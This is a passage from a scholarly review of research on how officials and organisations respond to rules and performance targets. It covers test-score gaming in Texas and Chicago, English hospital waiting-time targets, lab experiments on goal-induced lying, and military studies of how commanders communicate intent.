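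Some evidence suggests that an official's rigidity varies with the client rather than being a fixed trait. In Maynard-Moody and Musheno's study, as summarised by DeHart-Davis, police officers, teachers and counsellors bent rules for clients they considered deserving, sometimes at professional risk, and applied the same rules strictly to clients they considered undeserving. When they were strict, they were using the rules to carry out a moral judgement they had already made, though a claimant might conclude that they cared only about the rules.

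In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates asked why officials work when their superiors can seldom watch them, and argued that officials' own preferences and their colleagues' example matter more than supervision. *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018) describes two of the book's results. Independent observers found that police officers who had more contact with fellow officers and supervisors during a shift also spent more time on personal business or goofing off. Social workers with influential colleagues were more likely to bend rules and to take paperwork home, but no more likely to falsify it.

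Officers who want to waste an hour may seek out company, so the findings on the police do not prove that company causes idleness. The social workers do not fit a simple scale from diligent to slack. Among them, the influence of colleagues was associated with both breaking rules and doing unpaid work, which makes sense if colleagues pass on a view of what the job is for.

### Separating selection from effect

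DeHart-Davis reports a study by Allinson that found that people in more centralised organisations had less bureaucratic attitudes. Allinson suspected that this was because decentralised organisations recruited people with bureaucratic personalities, while centralised ones recruited their opposites.

An older comparison by Gordon, which she cites, suggests that the setting affects how people view rules. Young men in a naval prison, a juvenile detention centre and similar institutions were more likely than school and college students to think that people should follow rules strictly. Selection is an unlikely explanation, because people are not sent to a naval prison for favouring strict obedience to rules. The prisoners may, however, have given the answer they thought their guards would like.

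Random assignment removes the problem of selection. Borry and colleagues asked 74 students of public administration to imagine that they were supervisors and that an employee had too many unexcused absences. A rule required them to suspend the employee for a week. The researchers alternated two versions of the form as they handed them out, one in which the rule was written down and one in which it was not. Students with the written rule were much more likely to follow it. A second experiment, with public managers, also varied whether the organisation applied the rule consistently, and the researchers then surveyed employees of two local governments. Together, the results suggest that people follow rules more when the rules are written and when others apply them consistently, with mixed evidence that the two strengthen each other.

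The students read the case in a few minutes, which is too little time for their character to change. Borry and colleagues suggest that written rules focus attention and seem more legitimate than unwritten ones. Some obedience that looks like attachment may therefore be a reasonable response to a rule that appears fair and official. The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of following the rule for twenty years, and nobody had to face the suspended employee afterwards.

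### What survives of Merton's account

The case studies support Merton's account of how officials behave better than his account of why. Blau, Gouldner and Crozier all saw people follow procedures in ways that defeated the procedures' purpose, and all attributed this to how the organisation treated those people. But they explained the behaviour mostly as calculation: people feared a superior, wanted an advantage in bargaining, or sought protection from favouritism. None of the three followed officials over a whole career, so Merton's claim that officials become attached to the rules remains possible but largely untested.

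Merton's idea that secure careers make people rigid has the least support. Kohn found more flexibility among people in better-protected jobs, Blau found rigidity among the insecure, and the most secure supervisors in Crozier's study were mostly indifferent. Yet Kohn and Schooler's results support Merton's more basic premise that work shapes the mind. If complex work makes people more flexible, simple and repetitive work should make them less so. A clerk who spends twenty years checking forms against a list may therefore become as rigid as Merton feared, while an investigator with equal job security may stay flexible.

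## Records of public services run by numbers

Blau watched about a dozen interviewers respond to their placement figures. Administrative records cover thousands of schools or hospitals, so researchers can use them to estimate how common such responses are. A better figure may come from better work, gaming or both, so researchers look for a pattern in the records that gaming would produce but honest improvement would not.

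### Exempting pupils in Texas

A public agency's output, such as inspections made or cases solved, often serves as a proxy for its performance. In *Goal displacement*, Bohte and Meier (2000) use the term "organisational cheating" for deliberately manipulating outputs to make an agency's work look as good as possible. They studied Texas school districts, which could raise their pass rates on standardised tests by exempting pupils who were likely to fail.

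Bohte and Meier found that cheating was associated with scarce resources and extremely demanding tasks. A poor district with many struggling pupils has few honest ways to raise its pass rate quickly. But it may also have more pupils with a good reason to be exempt from the test, so a high exemption rate is not in itself proof of cheating.

Organisational cheating can be legal. Manna, Moffitt and Delcourt (2012), in *Accountability Games*, apply the term to American states that followed the letter of a federal school law but violated its spirit. A state might plan only small gains in the years before Congress was due to renew the law. Bohte and Meier class maximising outputs, whether or not this serves the agency's purpose, as a form of goal displacement, but the officials involved may still remember the real goal.

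In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback (2006) used the details of the Texas school rating system to work out which schools had most to gain from exempting pupils. From 1993 the state put schools into four categories, mainly according to the share of pupils who passed its tests. The highest-rated schools did not have to follow some regulations, and the state could reorganise the lowest-rated. From 1994 a school had to reach the required pass rate among all its pupils and separately among its White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils, where those groups were large enough. Pupils in special education, absentees and recent arrivals in the district did not count towards the pass rates.

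Suppose a school has 100 pupils whose results count, expects 68 of them to pass and needs a pass rate of 70 per cent for a higher rating. If it exempts three pupils who would have failed, its rate becomes 68 out of 97, or 70.1 per cent, and it gets the higher rating although no one has learned anything more. A school that expected only 60 passes would gain nothing from the same three exemptions, because its rate would rise only to 62 per cent.

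Cullen and Reback compared groups of pupils within the same school and year, which ruled out causes that affected the whole school, such as a new head or a larger budget. If a group's earlier scores suggested that it would miss the threshold, its exemption rate rose by 0.6 percentage points more than that of other groups. When the researchers also allowed each group in each school its own trend, the difference was 1.7 points overall, 2.3 for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for Black pupils, with no similar effect for White pupils.

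Cullen and Reback also followed schools from one year to the next as the thresholds rose. Just under half of schools increased their exemptions in a typical year. Where extra exemptions had become more useful for reaching the same rating as before, schools were 3.4 percentage points more likely to increase them, mostly through special education and absences. A stronger incentive made an increase more likely but not larger. They call the gaming moderate.

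The state's totals would not have revealed it. The average exemption rate fell after 1995, largely because fewer pupils counted as recent arrivals, and the state tightened the way it identified them in 1997. Exemptions also could not explain most of the improvement in results. The average pass rate of Black pupils in mathematics rose from 41 to 73 per cent between 1994 and 1998. A school would have had to exempt 44 of every 100 pupils, all of whom would have failed, to achieve that rise by exemptions alone. Some of the rise may still reflect teaching aimed narrowly at the test, since Cullen and Reback report mixed evidence on whether such gains carry over to other exams.

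In 1999 Texas began to count the scores of pupils in special education who took the test. This prevented one kind of gaming but put schools with many disabled pupils at a disadvantage. Cullen and Reback think some conflict between preventing gaming and treating schools fairly is inevitable, because any allowance for pupils' circumstances gives schools a reason to reclassify pupils.

### Altered answers in Chicago and Georgia

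A school can also raise its results by changing pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They looked for two signs of cheating in all the pupils' answers to the city's yearly multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000.

One sign was a large gain that did not last. If g₁ is a class's percentile rank for its gain this year, and g₂ is the same pupils' rank for their gain the following year, the measure is

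g₁² + (1 − g₂)².

A class with average gains in both years scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class whose gains are at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might be at the 95th percentile this year and make an average gain the next, which scores 1.15.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, so the researchers searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

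Strange answers and large temporary gains can each occur without cheating, and in ordinary classes the two were almost unrelated. But among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with large temporary gains rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in ordinary classes to predict how many of these classes would have large gains without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Their estimate ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of all classes, depending on the cutoff they used.

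They tested the method on real answers that they had altered. When they corrected six answers for half a class, the method detected the cheating less than 60 per cent of the time, and it missed almost all smaller changes. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of classes in which they had simulated a good teacher achieving the same gain. The true rate of cheating was therefore probably higher than the estimate.

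In 2002 the Chicago school system let researchers retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows the gains in reading since the previous year, in the test's standard score units. The citywide average gain on the original test was 14.3.

| Classes | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
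| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers had named the suspect classes before the retest. The second row also shows that some teachers may have cheated to make a poor year look normal, and a search for remarkable results would miss such cheating.

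Cheating increased when more depended on the tests. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached national norms in reading, and it began to make some low-scoring pupils repeat a year. Before the reform, classes met the researchers' strictest definition of cheating on about 1 per cent of tests. For classes one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the rate by about half a percentage point. Stronger classes, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. Probation had this effect even though the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

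Jacob and Levitt use "teacher cheating" to include cheating by administrators, and their data do not show who altered an answer sheet. A class was more likely to look suspicious on a subject if other classes in its school did, which may mean that a principal or test coordinator sometimes organised the cheating. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of elementary schools in Georgia, gives more direct evidence of this from administrative data, surveys and archival documents. It concludes that large outbreaks tend to occur when decisions to break the rules move up the hierarchy, and school and district leaders push their subordinates to cheat together.

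The best-known case in Georgia is Atlanta, where a court convicted 11 teachers and administrators of racketeering and other crimes in 2015. Ethics Unwrapped's *Making the Grade* reports the prosecutors' claim that the superintendent had encouraged a corrupt system that rewarded high scores and punished low ones. If large outbreaks of cheating usually start this way, they are not a form of control loss, because the goal changed higher up and the order then reached the classroom intact.

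### Whom to train and when to count them

Unlike schools, which must take the pupils in their area, some agencies can choose whom they serve. From the early 1980s, under the Job Training Partnership Act, the US government judged local training centres partly by trainees' employment and wages when they left the programme or soon afterwards. A centre could improve these figures by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. Economists call this cream-skimming. Cullen and Reback describe the research on it as the most extensive earlier work on how agencies manipulate their caseloads.

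The economist James Heckman and his colleagues studied applicants to one centre and found that caseworkers tended to favour the people who were hardest to place, even though this hurt the centre's figures. Like the employees in DeHart-Davis's survey who were most committed to public service, these caseworkers kept to their own view of the job despite the measure. In related work, Heckman and his co-authors found that trainees' early employment and wages were a poor guide to how much the training had raised their later earnings. Cream-skimming may therefore do less damage than expected, because the people it excludes are not necessarily those who would have benefited most.

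Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied when job-training centres reported their results. A centre recorded whether a trainee had a job on the day it closed his file, and managers had some freedom to choose that day. They could immediately close the file of a trainee who had a job, and keep an unemployed trainee's file open in the hope that he would find one. Courty and Marschke found that centres timed their reports to improve their chances of an award, and that this practice was associated with less effective training.

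### Waiting times in England

In all these cases, the measure reflected what the public wanted only indirectly. But patients who need an operation want to wait less, so a waiting-time target measures part of the goal directly.

From 2001 the English health service published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each of its trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. The rating drew on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad result. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production planning.

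From 1996 ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 this became a key target for the star ratings, and managers' careers began to depend on it. By the end of that year even the worst service reported almost 70 per cent.

The maximum permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared England with Scotland to test whether the new regime had shortened waits. Scotland had the same kind of health service but did not dismiss managers over missed targets. Suppose the share of patients waiting over a year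 fell from 10 to 3 per cent in England and from 10 to 8 per cent in Scotland. The regime's estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, the difference between England's 7-point fall and Scotland's 2-point fall.

Propper and colleagues estimated that the regime reduced the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, and the number waiting a year or more by nearly 60 per cent. The size of the fall differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed one. The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* adds that shorter waits, which the policy did not focus on, also fell. This is evidence against the suspicion that hospitals cleared the longest waits by making other patients wait longer.

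Health spending may have risen faster in England than in Scotland, which could explain some of the difference. Propper and colleagues also acknowledge that their data cannot show unintended consequences. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010), a later study of the same policy, suggests that targets may work where most people agree that performance must improve. That condition was probably met in England, where few doctors or patients would have defended an 18-month wait.

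### How much of the goal the measure covers

Even in England, the waiting-time targets covered only some of what patients needed. Bevan and Hood cite a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, probably an underestimate. The multitask model predicts this shift of effort, and the hospital could have made it while reporting only true figures about new patients.

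The star ratings were also a poor guide to care in general. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. They point out that a trust with three stars could have a scandalously bad clinical service, and a trust with no stars could have an excellent one.

When a measure covers a service's goals well, selfish motives do less harm, because even a purely selfish manager has to do something useful to raise the figure. A hospital that shortens its queue to save its chief executive's job still treats patients sooner. By contrast, a Chicago teacher who altered an answer sheet raised the pupil's score without teaching the pupil anything.

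### Who reports the figure

The hospitals' data came largely from the trusts whose ratings depended on it. For 2004–05, the trusts reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department. In a survey, only 77 per cent of patients said the same. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the 19-point gap is large. In the corresponding survey two years earlier, 69 per cent of patients reported stays under four hours, so patients' accounts also suggest an improvement, though a much smaller one than the official figures might suggest.

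Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found errors in the waiting-time data at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, but no one checked the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood suggest that central government had little interest in looking for false figures because ministers wanted to announce success. They note that Soviet supervisors, who were judged by the same indicators as the factories below them, often connived at the gaming.

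Most Chicago teachers swapped classes to give the test, but third-grade teachers could test their own pupils. Classes tested by their own teacher were about 50 per cent more likely to look suspicious. Classes that mixed two grades, and so needed two sets of correct answers, were 65 per cent less likely. Jacob and Levitt think that cheap safeguards, like those used for American university entrance tests, would prevent most cheating of this kind. But independent reporting guards only against false figures, so it would not have brought the eye patients back for their appointments.

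### How sharp the threshold is

A threshold effect occurs when a reward depends on crossing a line, and people focus on cases close to the line and neglect the rest. Under the eight-minute target, an ambulance service that could not reach a remote farmhouse in time gained nothing by arriving after 15 minutes instead of 25. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some services moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. In Chicago, cheating teachers most often helped pupils who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally the year before. A few extra correct answers could lift these pupils to the national norm, which decided whether a school went on probation.

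Thresholds also give good performers a reason to hold back. If this year's result determines next year's target, a manager who does very well will face a harder target next year. The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise Soviet factory director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". English hospitals had less reason to hold back on waiting times, because the government had announced years in advance how the maximum wait would fall.

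A sharp cutoff makes gaming more attractive but also easier to detect. In accurate records, the number of ambulance responses declines unevenly with each extra minute of response time. At some services it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified slightly late arrivals. A spike can also be genuine. The number of patients leaving emergency departments peaked at four hours after arrival, possibly because staff hurried to treat anyone close to the limit. Those patients would have been seen sooner, though perhaps ahead of sicker ones.

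Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards, checking the data independently, and adding unannounced visits, though they do not expect these measures to eliminate gaming. The secrecy and unannounced visits would work like Tullock's random checks.

### Motive

Records contain what people did, but researchers have to infer why. A Texas teacher who had a struggling child exempted from a test may have wanted a better rating for the school, or may have thought the test would only humiliate the child. After 1996, a Chicago teacher could alter answers to protect her school or to save a pupil from repeating a year. In each case, the record would be the same whatever the teacher's motive. Nine English trusts adjusted their waiting lists improperly. Some of the changes were apparently deliberate, but junior staff made others by following an established procedure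 that was incorrect.

The speed of the schools' responses suggests calculation rather than the attachment that Merton described. Cheating in Chicago rose in the classes that the new policies threatened, and Texas schools changed which special-education pupils they tested once the state decided to count their scores. However, these findings are averages over many schools, so some staff may still have come to see the pass rate as the purpose of their work.

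Bevan and Hood sort managers by how they respond to targets. Some voluntarily report their own failures, and others make an honest effort but do not draw attention to their failures. Some share the government's goals but game the figures when they have reason and opportunity, and a few reject the goals and falsify data to hide what they do. The government could not tell how many managers of each type it had. When a trust reported that it had met its targets, the government did not know whether care had improved throughout, care had got worse where no one measured it, the trust had met the targets in a way that defeated their purpose, or the trust had not met them at all.

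Bevan and Hood also suspect that targets increase the share of managers who game them, because honest managers see gamers rewarded and learn to copy them. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same managers before and after a target was introduced, and know the true figures as well as the reported ones. Laboratory experiments can at least meet the second condition, because the researcher knows each person's real score.

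## Experiments with people given targets or a commander's intent

In a laboratory, researchers can compare what people report with what they actually did. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates a word puzzle and let them mark their own results. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words out of seven letters. The researchers gave three groups different instructions:

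- They told 57 students to do their best.
- They gave 44 students a target of nine words a round, with no reward for reaching it.
- They gave 53 students the same target and $2 for each round in which they reached it.

Only about a tenth of the students in a pilot study had reached nine words, so most students were likely to miss the target. Students who were offered a reward paid themselves from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. The others received $10 whatever their results.

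Afterwards the students had plenty of time and a Scrabble dictionary to check their words. On a separate answer sheet, they marked whether they had made nine or more words in each round. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their words and their answer sheets into different sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. However, a final round had given each student a unique set of letters, which appeared on both papers, so the experimenters could match the papers without knowing whose they were.

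| | Do your best | Target, no reward | Target with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds with nine or more words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds reported as having nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims when one word short | 14.8% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

The share of successful rounds was actually about 12 percentage points higher with the rewarded target, but a manager who saw only the answer sheets would think it was about 20 points higher. Even the 12-point difference may overstate the target's effect, because the groups' average numbers of valid words did not differ significantly.

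Students were most likely to lie when they had just missed the target. Those who could earn a reward claimed nine words in 16 of the 33 cases where they had made eight valid ones. Some students in the two target groups overstated their results in some rounds and reported them honestly in others. They had made an average of 7.46 words in the rounds they overstated and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify and a narrow miss is harder to admit. The English ambulance response times that bunched just under eight minutes fit the same pattern.

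Carelessness does not explain the pattern. Careless students should sometimes fail to claim rounds in which they had succeeded, as well as claim rounds in which they had failed. In both target groups, students overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them, relative to their opportunities to do each, but students told to do their best did not.

The targets mainly increased the number of students who overstated, with no significant effect on how many rounds each of them overstated. This partly supports Bevan and Hood's suspicion that targets increase the share of people who game them. Imitation is very unlikely to be the reason here, though, because the students marked their sheets anonymously and had little chance to imitate anyone.

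The purely selfish agent assumed in the incentive models would have claimed all seven rounds and kept the $14. Most students did not overstate at all, and those who did were selective. Only one student took money for a round they admitted missing, and took only $1. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that making a false claim first helped people justify taking the money.

### Targets, comparison and money

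The evidence that a target alone leads to lying is weaker than the table suggests. Ten of the 44 students with an unrewarded target overstated at least once, against six of the 57 told to do their best. This difference was just significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant on a two-sided test. The difference between the rewarded and unrewarded targets was not significant.

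In *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (2017, revised June 2026), Chao and Larkin ran an experiment with a task that took real effort. They separated the effects of the target, comparison with other people and pay, which goal-based systems combine. Targets alone produced minimal cheating. Cheating rose substantially when they framed the target as a comparison with others or increased the pay for each further unit of performance.

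The two experiments may not conflict. Schweitzer and colleagues told the students with an unrewarded target that many students in earlier studies had made nine or more words. A student who made eight had therefore done worse than many others apparently had, so the target involved social comparison even without money. If comparison is enough to tempt people to cheat, a government that stops paying schools or hospitals for results but still publishes their rankings may still have much of the problem.

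The form of payment also affects how much people cheat. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* describes an experiment with a similar word puzzle and three pay schemes: a bonus for reaching a target, a fixed amount per word, and a tournament. Participants produced about the same number of correct words under each scheme, but they cheated significantly more under the target. One reason may be that a single false word can earn more under a target. A student who has eight words and claims nine gains $2 under the target that Schweitzer and colleagues used, but would gain only 25 cents at a rate of 25 cents per word.

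The tournament result complicates Chao and Larkin's finding, since a tournament compares people by design. Perhaps its competitors cheated less than people with a target because they could not know how many false words they would need to win, whereas a student with a target of nine always knows how many they need to reach it.

These experiments offer little evidence about whether people come to value a target for its own sake, because an hour with a word puzzle is too short for that to happen. Participants could also game the target only by lying about their results, whereas employees often have other ways. Schweitzer and colleagues describe how the retailer Sears set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car-repair shops in the early 1990s. Investigators in California found that the shops had done unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time. An auditor who checked only whether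 the repairs had been done would have found nothing wrong.

### Two surprises for each company commander

Unlike the lieutenant at the bridge, who did not know what his order was for, the students who overstated their results knew what the researchers had asked for. Finding out how often honest subordinates misjudge their superior's purpose therefore requires a different kind of experiment. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, and David Woods of Ohio State University ran one with serving officers.

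*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) compares a commander to a supervisor in air traffic control or a nuclear power plant. Both direct people at a distance, using plans that cannot anticipate every local condition. The paper cites an earlier field study of people working with an intelligent machine, in which solving the problem correctly meant departing from the set procedure in 78 per cent of cases. A subordinate can go wrong by following a procedure that no longer fits, or by departing from it without knowing enough about the wider goal.

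Their exercise took place in garrison and had five steps:

1. The researchers gave four active-duty battalions a brigade's order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. They based it on a scenario from the Army's National Training Center.
2. Each battalion commander and his staff spent a week writing their own order, which included a statement of the commander's intent.
3. The battalion's four company commanders spent another week writing orders for their companies, and then briefed them back to the battalion commander.
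4. An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their task, but they could still serve the battalion's wider objective. In the other, they had completed the task easily and had to decide what to do next.
5. The battalion commander said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders worked through the same reports aloud, on video, and the battalion commander judged whether their decisions matched his intent.

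According to the researchers, the battalion's statement of intent contained enough information to guide the decision in every case. The company commanders did not know that the research was about intent, and thought they were practising how to write orders.

In a study reported by Shattuck in Military Review (2000), sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of these decisions (53 per cent) as matching their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander made the expected decision only because he misread the situation. In another three, he chose something substantially different, but the battalion commander credited him with "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 decisions matched (34 per cent).

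The company commanders had already briefed their plans back, much as Sherman did for Grant, but such a briefing may not show how a subordinate will act once the plan has failed. Shattuck and Woods point out that a commander states his intent in one situation and the subordinate has to apply it in another. It might be more useful to ask subordinates at the briefing what they would do if the bridge were gone.

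The investigator tested only situations that the plan did not cover, so these figures do not estimate α, the fraction of intent that survives each step in Williamson's model. Suppose a tenth of a company commander's decisions arose in such situations, and he matched his superior's wishes in all the others. At the lower rate of 34 per cent, he would still match them in about 93 per cent of his decisions overall. The other 7 per cent would all be in situations that the plan did not cover, which is where armies intend statements of intent to guide decisions.

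### What the officers did wrong

Officers who matched their commander's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

Those who failed generally did not refer to the intent statement. Some also kept rigidly to their assigned mission when a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger goal at risk. A few would not act until they had more information. Others overlooked information about the enemy in the report, or made tactical mistakes. One decided to move his company to a new position, although it did not have time to get there and the enemy would have attacked its flank on the way.

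The battalion and company commanders sometimes disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant. For instance, two officers who define "delay" differently can both believe they have agreed on a plan. Neither has a reason to ask what the other meant, so they may discover the mistake only in battle.

Some of these failures had causes other than misunderstanding the commander's intent. The officer who misjudged his marching time, for example, may have known exactly what his commander wanted. Neither the article nor the chapter gives the number of officers who made each kind of mistake, so it is unclear how much a better intent statement could have helped.

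Nobody in the exercise could earn a bonus or improve their record by departing from the commander's intent. If anything, the company commanders had a reason to please the man who was judging them. Their decisions diverged anyway, which supports Williamson's claim that a superior would lose some control even if everyone shared his goals. But the officers may have brought habits from their ordinary careers. An officer who has learned that sticking to the mission is safer could do so in an exercise without thinking about blame.

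The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Those who had served longer did not appear to do better. This counts somewhat against the idea that people acquire implicit intent by working together, but 16 officers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Subordinates may also learn little from serving longer if they and their commanders never discuss how they would handle a surprise.

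### How much the 34 per cent can bear

The lower figure excludes three substantially different decisions that the battalion commanders accepted because they still carried out the intent. Excluding them is debatable, since mission command lets a subordinate reach the commander's goal in his own way. Counting these three as matches, and excluding only the three coincidences, gives a rate of 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent. The sample is so small that chance could easily move any of these rates by 15 percentage points in either direction, and all the orders came from one defensive scenario.

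Each battalion commander alone judged whether a decision matched his intent. Former battalion commanders also watched the videos and commented as neutral observers, but their judgements were not used to calculate the published rates. A mismatch therefore does not prove that the company commander was wrong. He may have found a better answer than his superior, as Petraeus perhaps did in Iraq.

The results are hard to interpret without knowing how often two experienced commanders agree when they read the same order and the same report. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, the company commanders did badly, but if they agree only half the time, much of the apparent loss of intent may have been ordinary disagreement about tactics, or about the balance between two objectives of the kind Smith and Dodd modelled. The exercise also had no companies working without an intent statement, so it cannot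 show whether the statements improved decisions.

### Writing the method into the intent

The intent statements themselves were part of the problem. The Army's doctrine at the time defined intent by purpose and desired end state, but commanders learned to include a section on method. Shattuck and Woods found that these sections were often very specific. They described a way to reach the goal, which helps only while that method remains possible. When something unforeseen makes that method impossible, the subordinate needs to know which other outcomes would be acceptable.

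Shattuck's article in Military Review reproduces an intent statement by a brigade commander at the National Training Center who took pride in writing them clearly. Most of it told each unit what to do, including which hill to secure and how to attack the enemy's main body. A battalion that could not take the hill would have failed to carry out the commander's intent, even if the brigade no longer needed the hill. Later, one of his battalion commanders asked what his unit's mission was. The brigade commander replied that if the unit failed, another force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the one the commander had worked hard to write.

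Commanders' intent statements also vary greatly in length, from 21 to 484 words among the 97 that the psychologist Gary Klein collected. A longer statement gives the commander more room to include his plan, though it is not necessarily too detailed about method.

A commander who leaves out the method entirely risks poor coordination between units. During Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, Moshe Dayan said he could give a unit commander a target, a route and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and tell him not to ask for more men. His brigades failed to coordinate, and once an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later admitted that he had given them too much independence. A commander can deal with this by putting the necessary coordination in the plan and using the intent statement to explain the plan's purpose.

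### Training for shared intent

Shattuck observed that the Army's schools taught officers to write intent statements but gave them almost no practice in interpreting or acting on them. He proposed that units use his exercise as training. The battalion's second-in-command would write three to five situation reports in which the plan had failed or succeeded unexpectedly. The commander and his subordinates would each reason through the reports on video and then watch the recordings together. They would compare their reasons as well as their decisions, since one officer's misunderstanding of the situation can lead him to choose the same action as another.

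All four battalion commanders in the original exercise said they had learned a lot. Shattuck predicted that the training would dramatically improve how units communicate and carry out intent, but he did not retest the company commanders to see whether their decisions now matched their superiors' more closely.

*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a simpler method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The researchers designed a folding card that a company commander could carry in a pocket and use during a meal or while stretching. The leader describes a situation, changes it with a series of "what if" questions, and asks his subordinates what they would do and why. He then explains how their answers differ from what he would want.

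The method aims mainly at implicit intent, because two leaders who agree with a commander's stated intent can still give opposite advice. In one sample scenario, the stated intent is "Mission first. People always." During a deployment in Afghanistan, a soldier returns from leave and reports that he saw a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar. He wants to know whether he should tell the husband, who is doing his job well but whose marriage is already in trouble.

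In the test, each leader discussed one tactical and one social scenario with his team for 45 to 75 minutes. Team members filled in a questionnaire before and after the session, which was used to measure how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's. Both the match and the teams' cohesion improved significantly. About 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

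The study had no comparison group, so any conversation of that length might have had the same effect. This is a serious possibility because the researchers put some of the teams together on the day and chose their leaders at random. Their members had a lot to learn about each other, whereas a company that has served together for a year might gain less. Orvis and colleagues also measured agreement on a questionnaire immediately after the discussion, and did not test whether subordinates would make the decisions their leader wanted in a situation nobody had discussed.

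Researchers could use Shattuck and Woods's exercise for that test. They could train half of a group of companies with the card, give the other half the same amount of time to discuss something else, and present all of them with new situation reports a month later. If the trained officers matched their commanders' decisions more often than the others did, that would be good evidence that a leader can teach implicit intent through discussion, without waiting for subordinates to learn it from their mistakes.

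## Testimony and records from armed forces

The officers in Shattuck and Woods's exercise could not help their careers by departing from their commander's intent. In ordinary service, superiors rate officers and compare their units' figures. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) describe how this affects reporting in the US Army, which teaches officers to explain an order's purpose and trust subordinates with the method. Wong and Gerras, retired Army officers who taught at West Point and later worked at the Army War College, conclude that officers routinely lie in official reports and that the Army's own demands encourage it.

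### 297 days of requirements

Wong and Gerras began with mandatory training, such as quarterly sessions on preventing sexual assault. In a 2002 study, Wong had found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available for it. Even a company that spent all 256 days on required training could have completed only 86 per cent of it, with no days left for training its own commander thought necessary. The shortfall may have been smaller if companies could meet two requirements at once.

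In 2012 the Army's inspector general examined companies in the cycle that prepared units for deployment. Companies could not complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of the 16 locations inspected. The finding supports the earlier count because the inspectors looked at working units, but it does not show how much the companies left undone.

Wong and Gerras add that units could rarely report that they had not complied. Suppose the Army sets 100 tasks of equal length, and a company has time for only 86 but must report all 100 complete. At least 14 of its reports will be false. The company commander chooses which tasks to skip, so in practice he decides which of the Army's orders are binding. His headquarters cannot tell from the reports which tasks were skipped, and another company may have skipped a different 14.

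The argument depends equally on the overload and the ban on admitting failure. If a commander could report 86 out of 100 without harming his career, he would be just as overworked, but he could report honestly.

### What officers admitted

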